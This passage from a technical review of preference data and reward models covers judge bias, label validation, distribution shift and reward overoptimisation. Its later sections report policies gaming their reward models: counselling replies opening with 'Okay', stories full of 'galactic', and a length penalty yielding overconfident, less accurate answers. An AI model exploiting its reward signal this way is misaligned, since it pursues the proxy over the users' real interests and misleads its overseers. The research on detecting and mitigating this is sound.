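The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own generator as judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons according to GPT-4o, but in only 40% according to Gemini. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, and the leakage score is the mean of the two results. In the experiment, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o with Gemini, 16.4% for Llama with Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o with Llama.

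A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair, because the formula compares them only with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same student for its formatting, the score would also be zero.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the generator. It was 19% to 22% when the generator was a small model trained on the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% when close relatives of those judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, replaced them, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. This supports using unrelated judges, but developers often don't disclose which models' outputs they trained on, so some relationships between models may be unknown.

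The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In another test, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, which reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

Leakage was only 5.2% when the students learned through DPO. But in that experiment, the large models chose between sampled answers and wrote none themselves, so the drop could come from the training method or from the students never imitating the large models' writing.

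These experiments measured bias towards finished models, not mistakes in checking preference pairs. The same bias would matter for pairs in which a generator writes only the chosen example, as in CLAIR, because a related judge might approve the label simply because its scores favour the generator's style. In one test, adjusting a judge's scores using human-labelled pairs reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt didn't help.

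### Separate generators and judges

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, kept generators and judges separate when they built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of transcripts from agents that use software tools. It covers complex planning, recovery from errors, refusal of harmful requests, and questions that the available tools can't answer. About 70% of the transcripts are natural runs, and the rest contain deliberate mistakes, some of which language models introduced through small edits.

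Judges score each transcript from 1 to 5, and the system takes the median. If the scores differ by two points or more, or the judges disagree about a serious fault such as an invented tool result, the transcript gets another review. The system discards cases that remain unclear. A judge then compares the two transcripts in each pair directly, and the system keeps the pair only if the comparison confirms the label.

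No model both wrote transcripts and judged them. The judges were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 is from the same family as GPT-5, which made some of the small edits, so some preference leakage is possible.

Two people independently chose the better transcript in 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals. If each transcript in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, these values correspond to agreement on about 86% and 93% of pairs. This shows that people can answer the question consistently, but not how often the models' label was right.

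That gap makes the low scores on the benchmark difficult to interpret. GPT-5 agreed with the label on only 46% of the 73 hardest planning pairs, and no evaluator averaged more than 70% across the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators often rewarded responses for making unnecessary tool calls or pointlessly repeating a failed call. Several evaluators did worse than chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. These results are reasons both to distrust the evaluators and to check labels that similar models produced.

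### Comparing the labels with human choices

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) compared constructed labels with people's choices. The method makes pairs of transcripts for testing AI judges of customer-service agents. A language model writes instructions that steer an agent towards bad, acceptable or good behaviour on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem). The agent attempts the same task under two of these instructions, and the transcript from the instruction for better behaviour is labelled as preferred.

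Two small open models then check the pairs without seeing the instructions or the label. Nemotron compares the transcripts in each pair first, and gpt-oss-120b checks the pairs that pass. If either model prefers the rejected transcript, the system discards the pair.

Six people checked 150 pairs, with three people choosing between the transcripts in each. The table uses their majority choice as the right answer.

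| Pairs | Number | Labels that matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 150 | 73.3% |
| Kept by Nemotron | 114 | 84.2% |
| Kept by both models | 104 | 84.6% |
| Rejected by Nemotron | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 80.0% |

Forty labels disagreed with the majority before the checks. Nemotron removed 22 of them, along with 14 pairs whose labels were right. gpt-oss-120b caught only two of the 18 errors that remained and discarded eight valid pairs.

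We would expect this if the two models tend to miss the same errors. gpt-oss-120b had also written the steering instructions and produced about a third of the transcripts. But with only ten rejected pairs, the true share of valid ones could range from about half to more than 90%.

Checking helped more on some criteria than on others. For clarity, agreement rose from 62% to 81%, though the models discarded almost half of the pairs. For friendliness, agreement rose only from 90% to 93%.

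The human reference labels are uncertain. All three annotators agreed on only 51% of the pairs, so another three people might have chosen differently on some of the pairs counted as errors. The annotators also worked at the same company as the researchers.

People checked only first attempts, so the sample leaves out any errors in replacement pairs. When the models reject a pair, the system generates a replacement, up to two times, and 230 of the final 1,000 pairs were replacements. In the sample, 16 of the 40 wrong labels passed both models. If a task always produces a wrongly labelled pair and each attempt has the same 40% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will pass 78% of the time. Repeated attempts can therefore undo much of the benefit of a strict filter.

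Chang and colleagues also checked the labels for one criterion, resolving the customer's problem, without using people or an AI judge. A program recorded whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Of the 329 pairs for this criterion, the chosen transcript scored higher in 49 and lower in nine. The scores were equal in the other 271, so they couldn't be used to check those labels.

### Keeping the label hidden

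The people who checked PADMÉ's pairs didn't know which transcript the system had labelled as better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence that this matters. Fifty people chose between AI answers and sometimes had to justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't report the switch 91% of the time.

Approving a proposed label is a different task, but it could lead to the same kind of acceptance. This may have contributed to the high agreement in Petukhova and Kochmar's study, where annotators assessed proposed labels.

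Language models are also open to suggestion. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then told them in a neutral tone that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always detected that this was false. When Wu instead said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. A model judging a disputed pair should therefore not see anyone else's opinion of it.

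### Why accuracy is a weak alarm

Developers could skip these checks and test the finished reward model instead. They usually measure held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. To find out whether this test reveals wrong labels, Wu swapped different proportions of the labels in a large set of human comparisons and trained reward models on the results, leaving the test set's labels unchanged.

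Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. But the model's reward margin, the average lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one, halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved when about 33% were wrong.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures can come apart. If people prefer answer A with probability *p* and a random share *s* of the labels is swapped, the training data favours A with probability

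(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.8. With correct labels, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39. If 10% of the labels are swapped, A is labelled better 74% of the time and the gap falls to 1.05. If 30% are swapped, A is labelled better 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.49, a drop of almost two thirds. Accuracy doesn't change, because A still gets the higher reward in every case.

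With limited data, the small model trained with 10% swapped labels ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two training runs on the same clean data would also differ on some pairs, so the swapped labels don't explain every change.

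The model also relied more on length as more labels were wrong. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

Mistakes on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward model lost almost all of its signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is somewhat surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss penalises disagreement most heavily on pairs with large gaps. It is also a problem for AI judges, whose mistakes are probably concentrated on close pairs.

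Systematic errors can be even harder to detect than random ones. In some of Curci and colleagues' data, the chosen answer is usually the longer one. When that happens, a reward model that scores answers only by length will do well on held-out pairs from the same generators, and making the pattern more consistent would raise its accuracy further. Wrong labels could at least lower the score on Wu's clean test set.

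Wu found that a statistical comparison with a reward model trained on the original labels detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time. Developers would need a clean dataset to make this comparison.

### What a sound validation would contain

The most important part is a blind human comparison. Annotators would see the two examples in random order and choose between them without seeing the label or any judge's opinion. Several annotators would judge each pair, so that developers could tell wrong labels from pairs on which people disagree. For questions of fact, such as a company's revenue, annotators would also need the source document.

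The sample should include rejected pairs as well as accepted ones. Without rejected pairs, Chang and colleagues couldn't have seen that gpt-oss-120b was discarding mostly valid data. The sample should also include replacements for rejected pairs and enough close cases to show whether errors cluster there. If about 90% of the labels are right, checking 385 pairs estimates that share to within about three percentage points. The same precision for each criterion requires that many pairs per criterion.

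The judges should come from model families that wrote none of the examples, and developers should measure how often the judges make the same mistakes on human-labelled pairs. Developers can also plant errors by swapping the labels on some pairs that people have already checked, then count how many the judges catch. This test may be too easy if natural errors remain because models have trouble detecting them. Annotators should also check edited pairs for unintended changes, since RATE's examples show how much a rewrite can alter besides the intended feature.

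Developers would then train reward models on checked and unchecked data, using equal numbers of pairs and several training runs, and test them on ordinary answers that people have compared. The published experiments with CAPS, PADMÉ and Plan-RewardBench don't include this comparison. Besides accuracy, the results should include the reward margin, how many rankings changed, and how strongly the reward depends on features such as length.

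## Does the learned reward fit the behaviour it will score?

Distribution shift can make a reward model fail even if every label is correct. The policy's answers change during training, and examples that a language model edited or wrote may not resemble those answers even at the start. When a larger model writes every chosen answer, the policy may never write anything similar.

### Right on every training pair, wrong later

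Suppose each fact added to a summary of a company report makes it better for readers, up to six facts, and each further fact makes it worse. Its true quality with *n* facts is 12*n* − *n*². The training pairs contain summaries with two to five facts, and the reward model learns to give one point per fact.

| Summaries | True quality | Learned reward | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair: 2 and 4 facts | 20 and 32 | 2 and 4 | Right |
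| Training pair: 3 and 5 facts | 27 and 35 | 3 and 5 | Right |
| New policy outputs: 8 and 10 facts | 32 and 20 | 8 and 10 | Wrong |

The learned reward ranks every training pair correctly, and none of the labels is wrong. But it encourages the policy to keep adding facts. Once the policy writes summaries with eight and ten facts, the reward model gives the ten-fact summary an 88% chance of being preferred, even though it is the worse one. Training on more pairs with two to five facts wouldn't correct this. If the same simple reward model learned only from summaries with eight to ten facts, it would subtract points for each fact and misrank the shorter summaries.

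*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this problem is general. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's answers is usually not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

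The policy's writing style may also differ from the generator's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. They used 4,800 answers written by 24 models. For each answer, they measured how likely each of ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models was to write it, adjusted for length. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's score, so a high result means the answer is unusually typical of that model.

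The table shows how these scores correlated with the rewards from five reward models. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rankings are identical. The average uses the absolute value of each correlation.

| Reward model | Average strength over ten models | Qwen2.5 7B style | Most negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
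| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

Most of the effects are small. Based on the squared correlations, style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 14% for the largest effect. The reward models didn't simply favour the style of the language models they were built from. Skywork Qwen 8B is based on Qwen3 8B, but its rewards correlated only 0.06 with that model's style.

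Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since answers that are relatively typical of a more capable model may be better. Qwen2.5 7B had the strongest positive correlation with all five reward models, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B had a negative or near-zero correlation with each. Fein and colleagues didn't rewrite the same content in different styles, which would have helped separate the effects of quality and style.

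*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that a policy can turn out much worse when trained with a reward model from a different model lineage than its own, even if that reward model has a high benchmark score. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may be part of the reason.

### When different models write the two answers

Differences in style cause more trouble when they reveal the label. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on safety data. They built the preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts. They tested each policy on 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as a successful attack.

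The table gives the average success rate over the six policies. Where it says "best" and "worst", a reward model made the selection.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | Policy's own | 57% |
| Larger open model's | Policy's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
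| Original human-labelled pair | Original human-labelled pair | 26% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
| Policy's own best | Policy's own worst | 14% |

Training on the policy's own answers gave the lowest attack rate for all six models. In separate experiments with general-purpose prompts, the different kinds of pairs led to similar scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the safety problem.

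To find out what the policies were learning, the team compared the pairs that used GPT-4o's answers with those that used only the policy's own. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the chosen and rejected answers apart almost perfectly. With the policy's own answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped. The researchers conclude that the policies had learned superficial differences between the sources instead of what makes an answer safe.

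The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain how an easy clue can interfere with learning anything else. A pair's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.007 when it is 5. Once the model has used the clue to produce a gap of 5, the pair has about 1/75 of its initial influence, so it does little to teach the model about safety. An ordinary reward model uses the same loss and could have this problem too, but the experiment didn't train one.

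The team couldn't identify the clue. In one dataset that paired human-preferred answers with the policy's own, 51% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing formatting artefacts, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance. With only 100 test requests, most of these differences could be noise.

The biggest differences in the table also have two possible causes. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer, that answer was chosen because GPT-4o wrote it, whereas a reward model labelled the pairs made entirely of the policy's own answers. It is fairer to compare those pairs with the others selected by a reward model. The success rates were 14% for the policy's own answers and 22% or 28% for the mixed pools. On a cruder keyword-based measure, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as the policy's own answers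 for all six policies. The study is therefore stronger evidence against always taking chosen answers from one source and rejected answers from another than against using several models.

### When other models' answers help more

A policy's own answers aren't much use if they are all poor. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy pairs with existing pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models. The starting models were Llama 3 8B, which had already been through preference training, and Zephyr 7B and Phi-2, which had only been trained to imitate example conversations.

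Each model had two rounds of DPO, and each round used one of the two kinds of data, giving four sequences. For on-policy data, the current policy wrote two new answers to every prompt. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so differences between labellers couldn't explain the results. The table shows the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval before and after a round of training.

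| Policy at the start of the round | Before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, after one UltraFeedback round | 27.7% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B, after one UltraFeedback round | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2, after one UltraFeedback round | 6.0% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

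On-policy data worked better for Llama in both rounds, and UltraFeedback worked better for Phi-2. For Zephyr, the better choice changed after the first round. Sun and colleagues propose that a policy first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, then high-quality examples to refine its behaviour.

On-policy and UltraFeedback pairs differ in more than which models wrote them, so the researchers added a control. They had Llama 3 8B write two answers to each prompt, labelled the pairs with PairRM and trained Zephyr on them. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were less varied than UltraFeedback's and of higher quality. The researchers measured variety by how much a model's probabilities for the two answers in a pair differed.

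In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, Zephyr's own answers by 5.6, and UltraFeedback by 12.7. So UltraFeedback's advantage didn't come simply from using another model's answers. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, more UltraFeedback data added 3.0, and Zephyr's own answers added 12.5. Quality can explain part of the change between rounds, but Zephyr's own answers still had an advantage over Llama's.

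Sun and colleagues also suggest choosing the data by having PairRM compare the policy's answers with the existing ones on 2,000 prompts. The developer then trains on whichever kind wins more often. This comparison takes about 3% as much compute as one pass through the full DPO dataset. It predicted the better source in most experiments, but failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. They tested two more models and another training method. The results show which pairs help a policy improve, but the researchers didn't train a new reward model, so they didn't test which pairs help one score the policy's later answers.

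*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise treats the source of the answers as a setting to tune. In several cases, DPO worked better with two randomly chosen answers from the model before training than with the best and worst of six.

### New pairs without new text

Another way to extend a small dataset is to generate new embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an answer's content, instead of new text. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents one such method of latent-space synthesis, called LENS. A language model first turns each answer into an embedding. A small network called a variational autoencoder compresses the embedding to 16 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. LENS then adds random noise to the compressed version and expands it into a new embedding.

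Each synthetic embedding keeps the label, "chosen" or "rejected", of the answer it was made from. The reward model, a small network that reads embeddings, trains on pairs of original and synthetic examples. An extra term in the autoencoder's training keeps chosen and rejected answers apart.

The labels are safe only if the noise doesn't reverse the preference. Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

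synthetic reward margin ≥ original reward margin − *A* × σ × √*d* − *B* × ε.

σ is the size of the noise, *d* is the number of compressed dimensions, ε limits the reconstruction error, and *A* and *B* are constants. If both constants are 1, σ is 0.1, *d* is 16 and ε is 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A margin of 2 would remain at least 1.5, but a margin of 0.3 could become −0.2, which would make the label wrong. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the autoencoder is accurate, the noise is small and the original preference is clear.

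The proof measures margins with the best possible reward for the original data. It doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will fit answers unlike that data. LENS generates examples close to existing ones, so in the earlier illustration it might produce something like a summary with four and a half facts, but probably not one with ten.

Tao and colleagues tested LENS on reward models, starting with 1,000 human preference pairs. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger reward model scored the selected answers. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20 when LENS made the dataset eight times larger, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generated new text. On summaries, LENS raised the score from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23 for the best text method.

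In this test, Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the new text for the other methods, so their training data came from the same model whose outputs the reward models later scored. LENS did better without that advantage and took less time, 0.4 hours in total compared with 5.2. However, a person can't read an embedding to check whether its label is right, and the experiments didn't include a policy that kept changing through reinforcement learning.

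### Editing, refreshing and testing

The main remedies for distribution shift have different costs and different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy's own outputs | A generator call for each edit, repeated as the policy changes | Mostly DPO and its variants for text; reward models for robots |
| Collect new pairs during training | New outputs and labels, plus retraining | Reward models and DPO |
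| Reweight the old pairs | Retraining, plus the starting policy's probability for every answer | Reward models |
| Test on current policy samples | New labels, without correcting the reward | Reward models |

Editing keeps at least one answer in each pair on-policy. In CLAIR, a stronger model revises the other answer, which may then have that model's style. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this by having the policy revise its own answers, but they relied on people to mark the faults. Both studies trained policies directly on the pairs, without a reward model. PRIMT trained reward models on edited robot trajectories, but its results don't show whether editing would keep a reward model for text accurate as the policy changes.

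Refreshing the pairs with new outputs addresses the shift more directly. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, 10,000 new pairs would cost $13,000 from people or roughly $100 to $200 from models. West-of-N refreshed its pairs this way, which improved a reward model's ability to find an updated policy's best answers. But new outputs aren't enough if their labels are poor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that errors become hard to correct once a policy stops producing varied answers.

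Ackermann and colleagues compared refreshing with reweighting, which needs no new outputs or labels. Their method gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

weight = (current probability of chosen × current probability of rejected) / (starting probability of chosen × starting probability of rejected).

If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 6. The probabilities of long texts can change enormously, so the team reduced the differences between weights by raising each one to the power of 0.001. A weight of a million becomes about 1.01. They retrained the reward model with these weights, continued training the policy and repeated the process.

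In their main tests, Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment. Summaries from a small Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting. A method that retrained the reward model on current outputs with synthetic labels reached 57.1% and did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons. The team had to reimplement that method, and its results varied widely between runs.

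Much of the gain may have come from a change to the penalty for drifting rather than from the reward model. The full method changed this penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. In a single-run test, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, adding only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Reweighting is also impossible if a closed model wrote the answers and its developer doesn't provide their probabilities.

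*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. This sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set.

To see when the reward needs fixing, a developer can sample pairs from the policy at several points in training, have people or a reliable judge compare them, and check how often the reward model agrees. At the same prices, 385 human comparisons would cost about $500 per check.

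A high score on a fixed benchmark can't replace this test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also found that benchmark scores did not accurately predict how well the trained policies performed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks still test reward models in isolation. It instead checks whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the answers a reward model selects and of the policies trained with it.

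## Does better preference data stop reward hacking?

A reward model can rank a fixed set of preference pairs accurately and still be a poor training target. A rare mistake barely lowers its accuracy on those pairs, but training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The policy can therefore learn to repeatedly produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

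Suppose one summary in a thousand describes a company's results as "historic", and the reward model wrongly scores those summaries above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a summary, so correcting the mistake would raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 1,000 summaries, there is a 63% chance that the chosen summary will use that word. Reinforcement learning can even produce a policy that uses it in every summary.

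### The overoptimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen quality rise and then fall as they optimised harder, but measuring the effect precisely would have taken a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained and validated smaller reward models on those pairs, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. As in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

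They described the curve using KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality is

- *d* × (α − β*d*) when the reward model picks the best of N answers, and
- *d* × (α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Their values differ between the two methods. In the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α / (2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

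Random error alone wouldn't make true quality fall. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then quality would keep rising with the reward, by half as much on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, which cleaner labels alone wouldn't prevent.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher true quality and less overoptimisation. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

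### Why picking the best of N is a milder test

Picking the best of N answers leaves the policy itself unchanged. The reward model can exploit only what the starting policy already writes, and the KL divergence grows slowly:

KL = ln N − (N − 1) / N.

When a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 2.5 nats for 32 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for drifting, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a long run can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

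Best-of-N selection is milder than reinforcement learning in practice because developers rarely sample enough answers to move far from the original model. Measured by KL divergence from that model, though, it improved quality faster than reinforcement learning and also overoptimised sooner.

### What more comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak's height depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true quality it reached when picking from up to 8,192 answers.

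The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The logarithm alone explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that returns diminish sharply than that this exact formula is correct.

The researchers explain the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. Each further draw is less likely to beat the best one so far. In their model, the gain can't exceed

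σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. In the most favourable case, *p* is 1. If K isn't the limit, 1,000 comparisons then allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%.

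The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without information about their quality, so it has little bearing on pairs that target a reward model's known mistakes. The experiments involved no human labels or policy training.

The case for optimism rests on targeted data of this kind. Reward models trained with Crome or RRM led to better answers than ordinary reward models did when researchers used them to select answers or DPO pairs, but these uses are easier tests than a long run of reinforcement learning.

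### Retraining against known exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran a harder test on a language model that acts as a counsellor. Their reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. They trained the counsellor against this reward model for 200 steps, with 512 replies per step, and evaluated the counsellor on MindEval, a benchmark where an AI judge rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6.

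The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

During another counselling run, a language model had listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, such as asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues used this list to repair the reward model. For the preferred examples, they chose replies that had none of the habits and had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each with a reply that answered the same message but had at least one of the habits. They added the resulting pairs, about 15,000 in all, to the original data and trained a new reward model.

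The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy was trained against the new model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

The researchers describe the new exploits as mostly different from the old ones. Some were clearly new, such as signing off with a single word like "Night." or telling patients that their remarks were "really useful". But "stacked multi-part questions" and repeating the patient's words at length before asking a question are on both lists, so the policy still used some of the old exploits after retraining.

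This is direct evidence against relying on a single round of better data, but it comes from one task. Baldo and colleagues published the retraining results only as curves, without numbers for how much higher or later the peak was. The new pairs weren't counterfactual edits, so the two replies in a pair could differ in many ways besides the listed habit. Because the original reward model helped choose the preferred replies, the new data may also have preserved biases that weren't on the list.

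### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the replies that scored above average for their prompt, and it can add one new penalty at a time. A candidate needs evidence from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new reply for all the current penalties, and the reward becomes

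reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

Suppose two replies to the same message score 1.4 and 1.0, and the first has two penalised habits. The penalties lower its reward to 0.4, so training now favours the second. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

The table shows each run's best benchmark score and its average score over the last quarter of training. The creative-writing benchmark is scored from 0 to 100.

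| Task and reward | Best score | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Policies trained with penalties received lower scores from the reward model but did better on both benchmarks. Their performance still declined slightly after peaking. The method also did better than the reward model alone in multi-turn conversations and with the retrained reward model.

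GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and was also the benchmark judge. As a check for bias, two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and both preferred the policy trained with penalties by margins at least as large as GLM 5.2's. But the biggest gain was on the part of MindEval that measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas, which many of the penalties target directly. The late average on that part was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without. On clinical accuracy, the difference was only 0.19 points. No clinicians rated the finished policies.

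The method can act on a bad habit only after it has appeared in several replies, and only if the language model labels it as bad. It also has to check every reply, which adds computation to training.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

The new pairs may have caused the one-word sign-offs. Many of the original 20 habits involved saying too much, so the new pairs could have taught the reward model to favour brevity. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study this kind of side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together. If a developer makes one less rewarding, the policy can raise its score through another.

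They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They tried three penalty sizes, including zero, and did four training runs with each. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
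| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also less accurate and more confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

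A length penalty can reward a policy for dropping warnings, because they take up space. Suppose a summary of a company report includes a ten-token note that the figures are unaudited. Under the strongest penalty, deleting the note gains 0.8 points. Even if the reward model deducts 0.3 points for the missing note, the policy gains 0.5 points overall. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, so greater confidence may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

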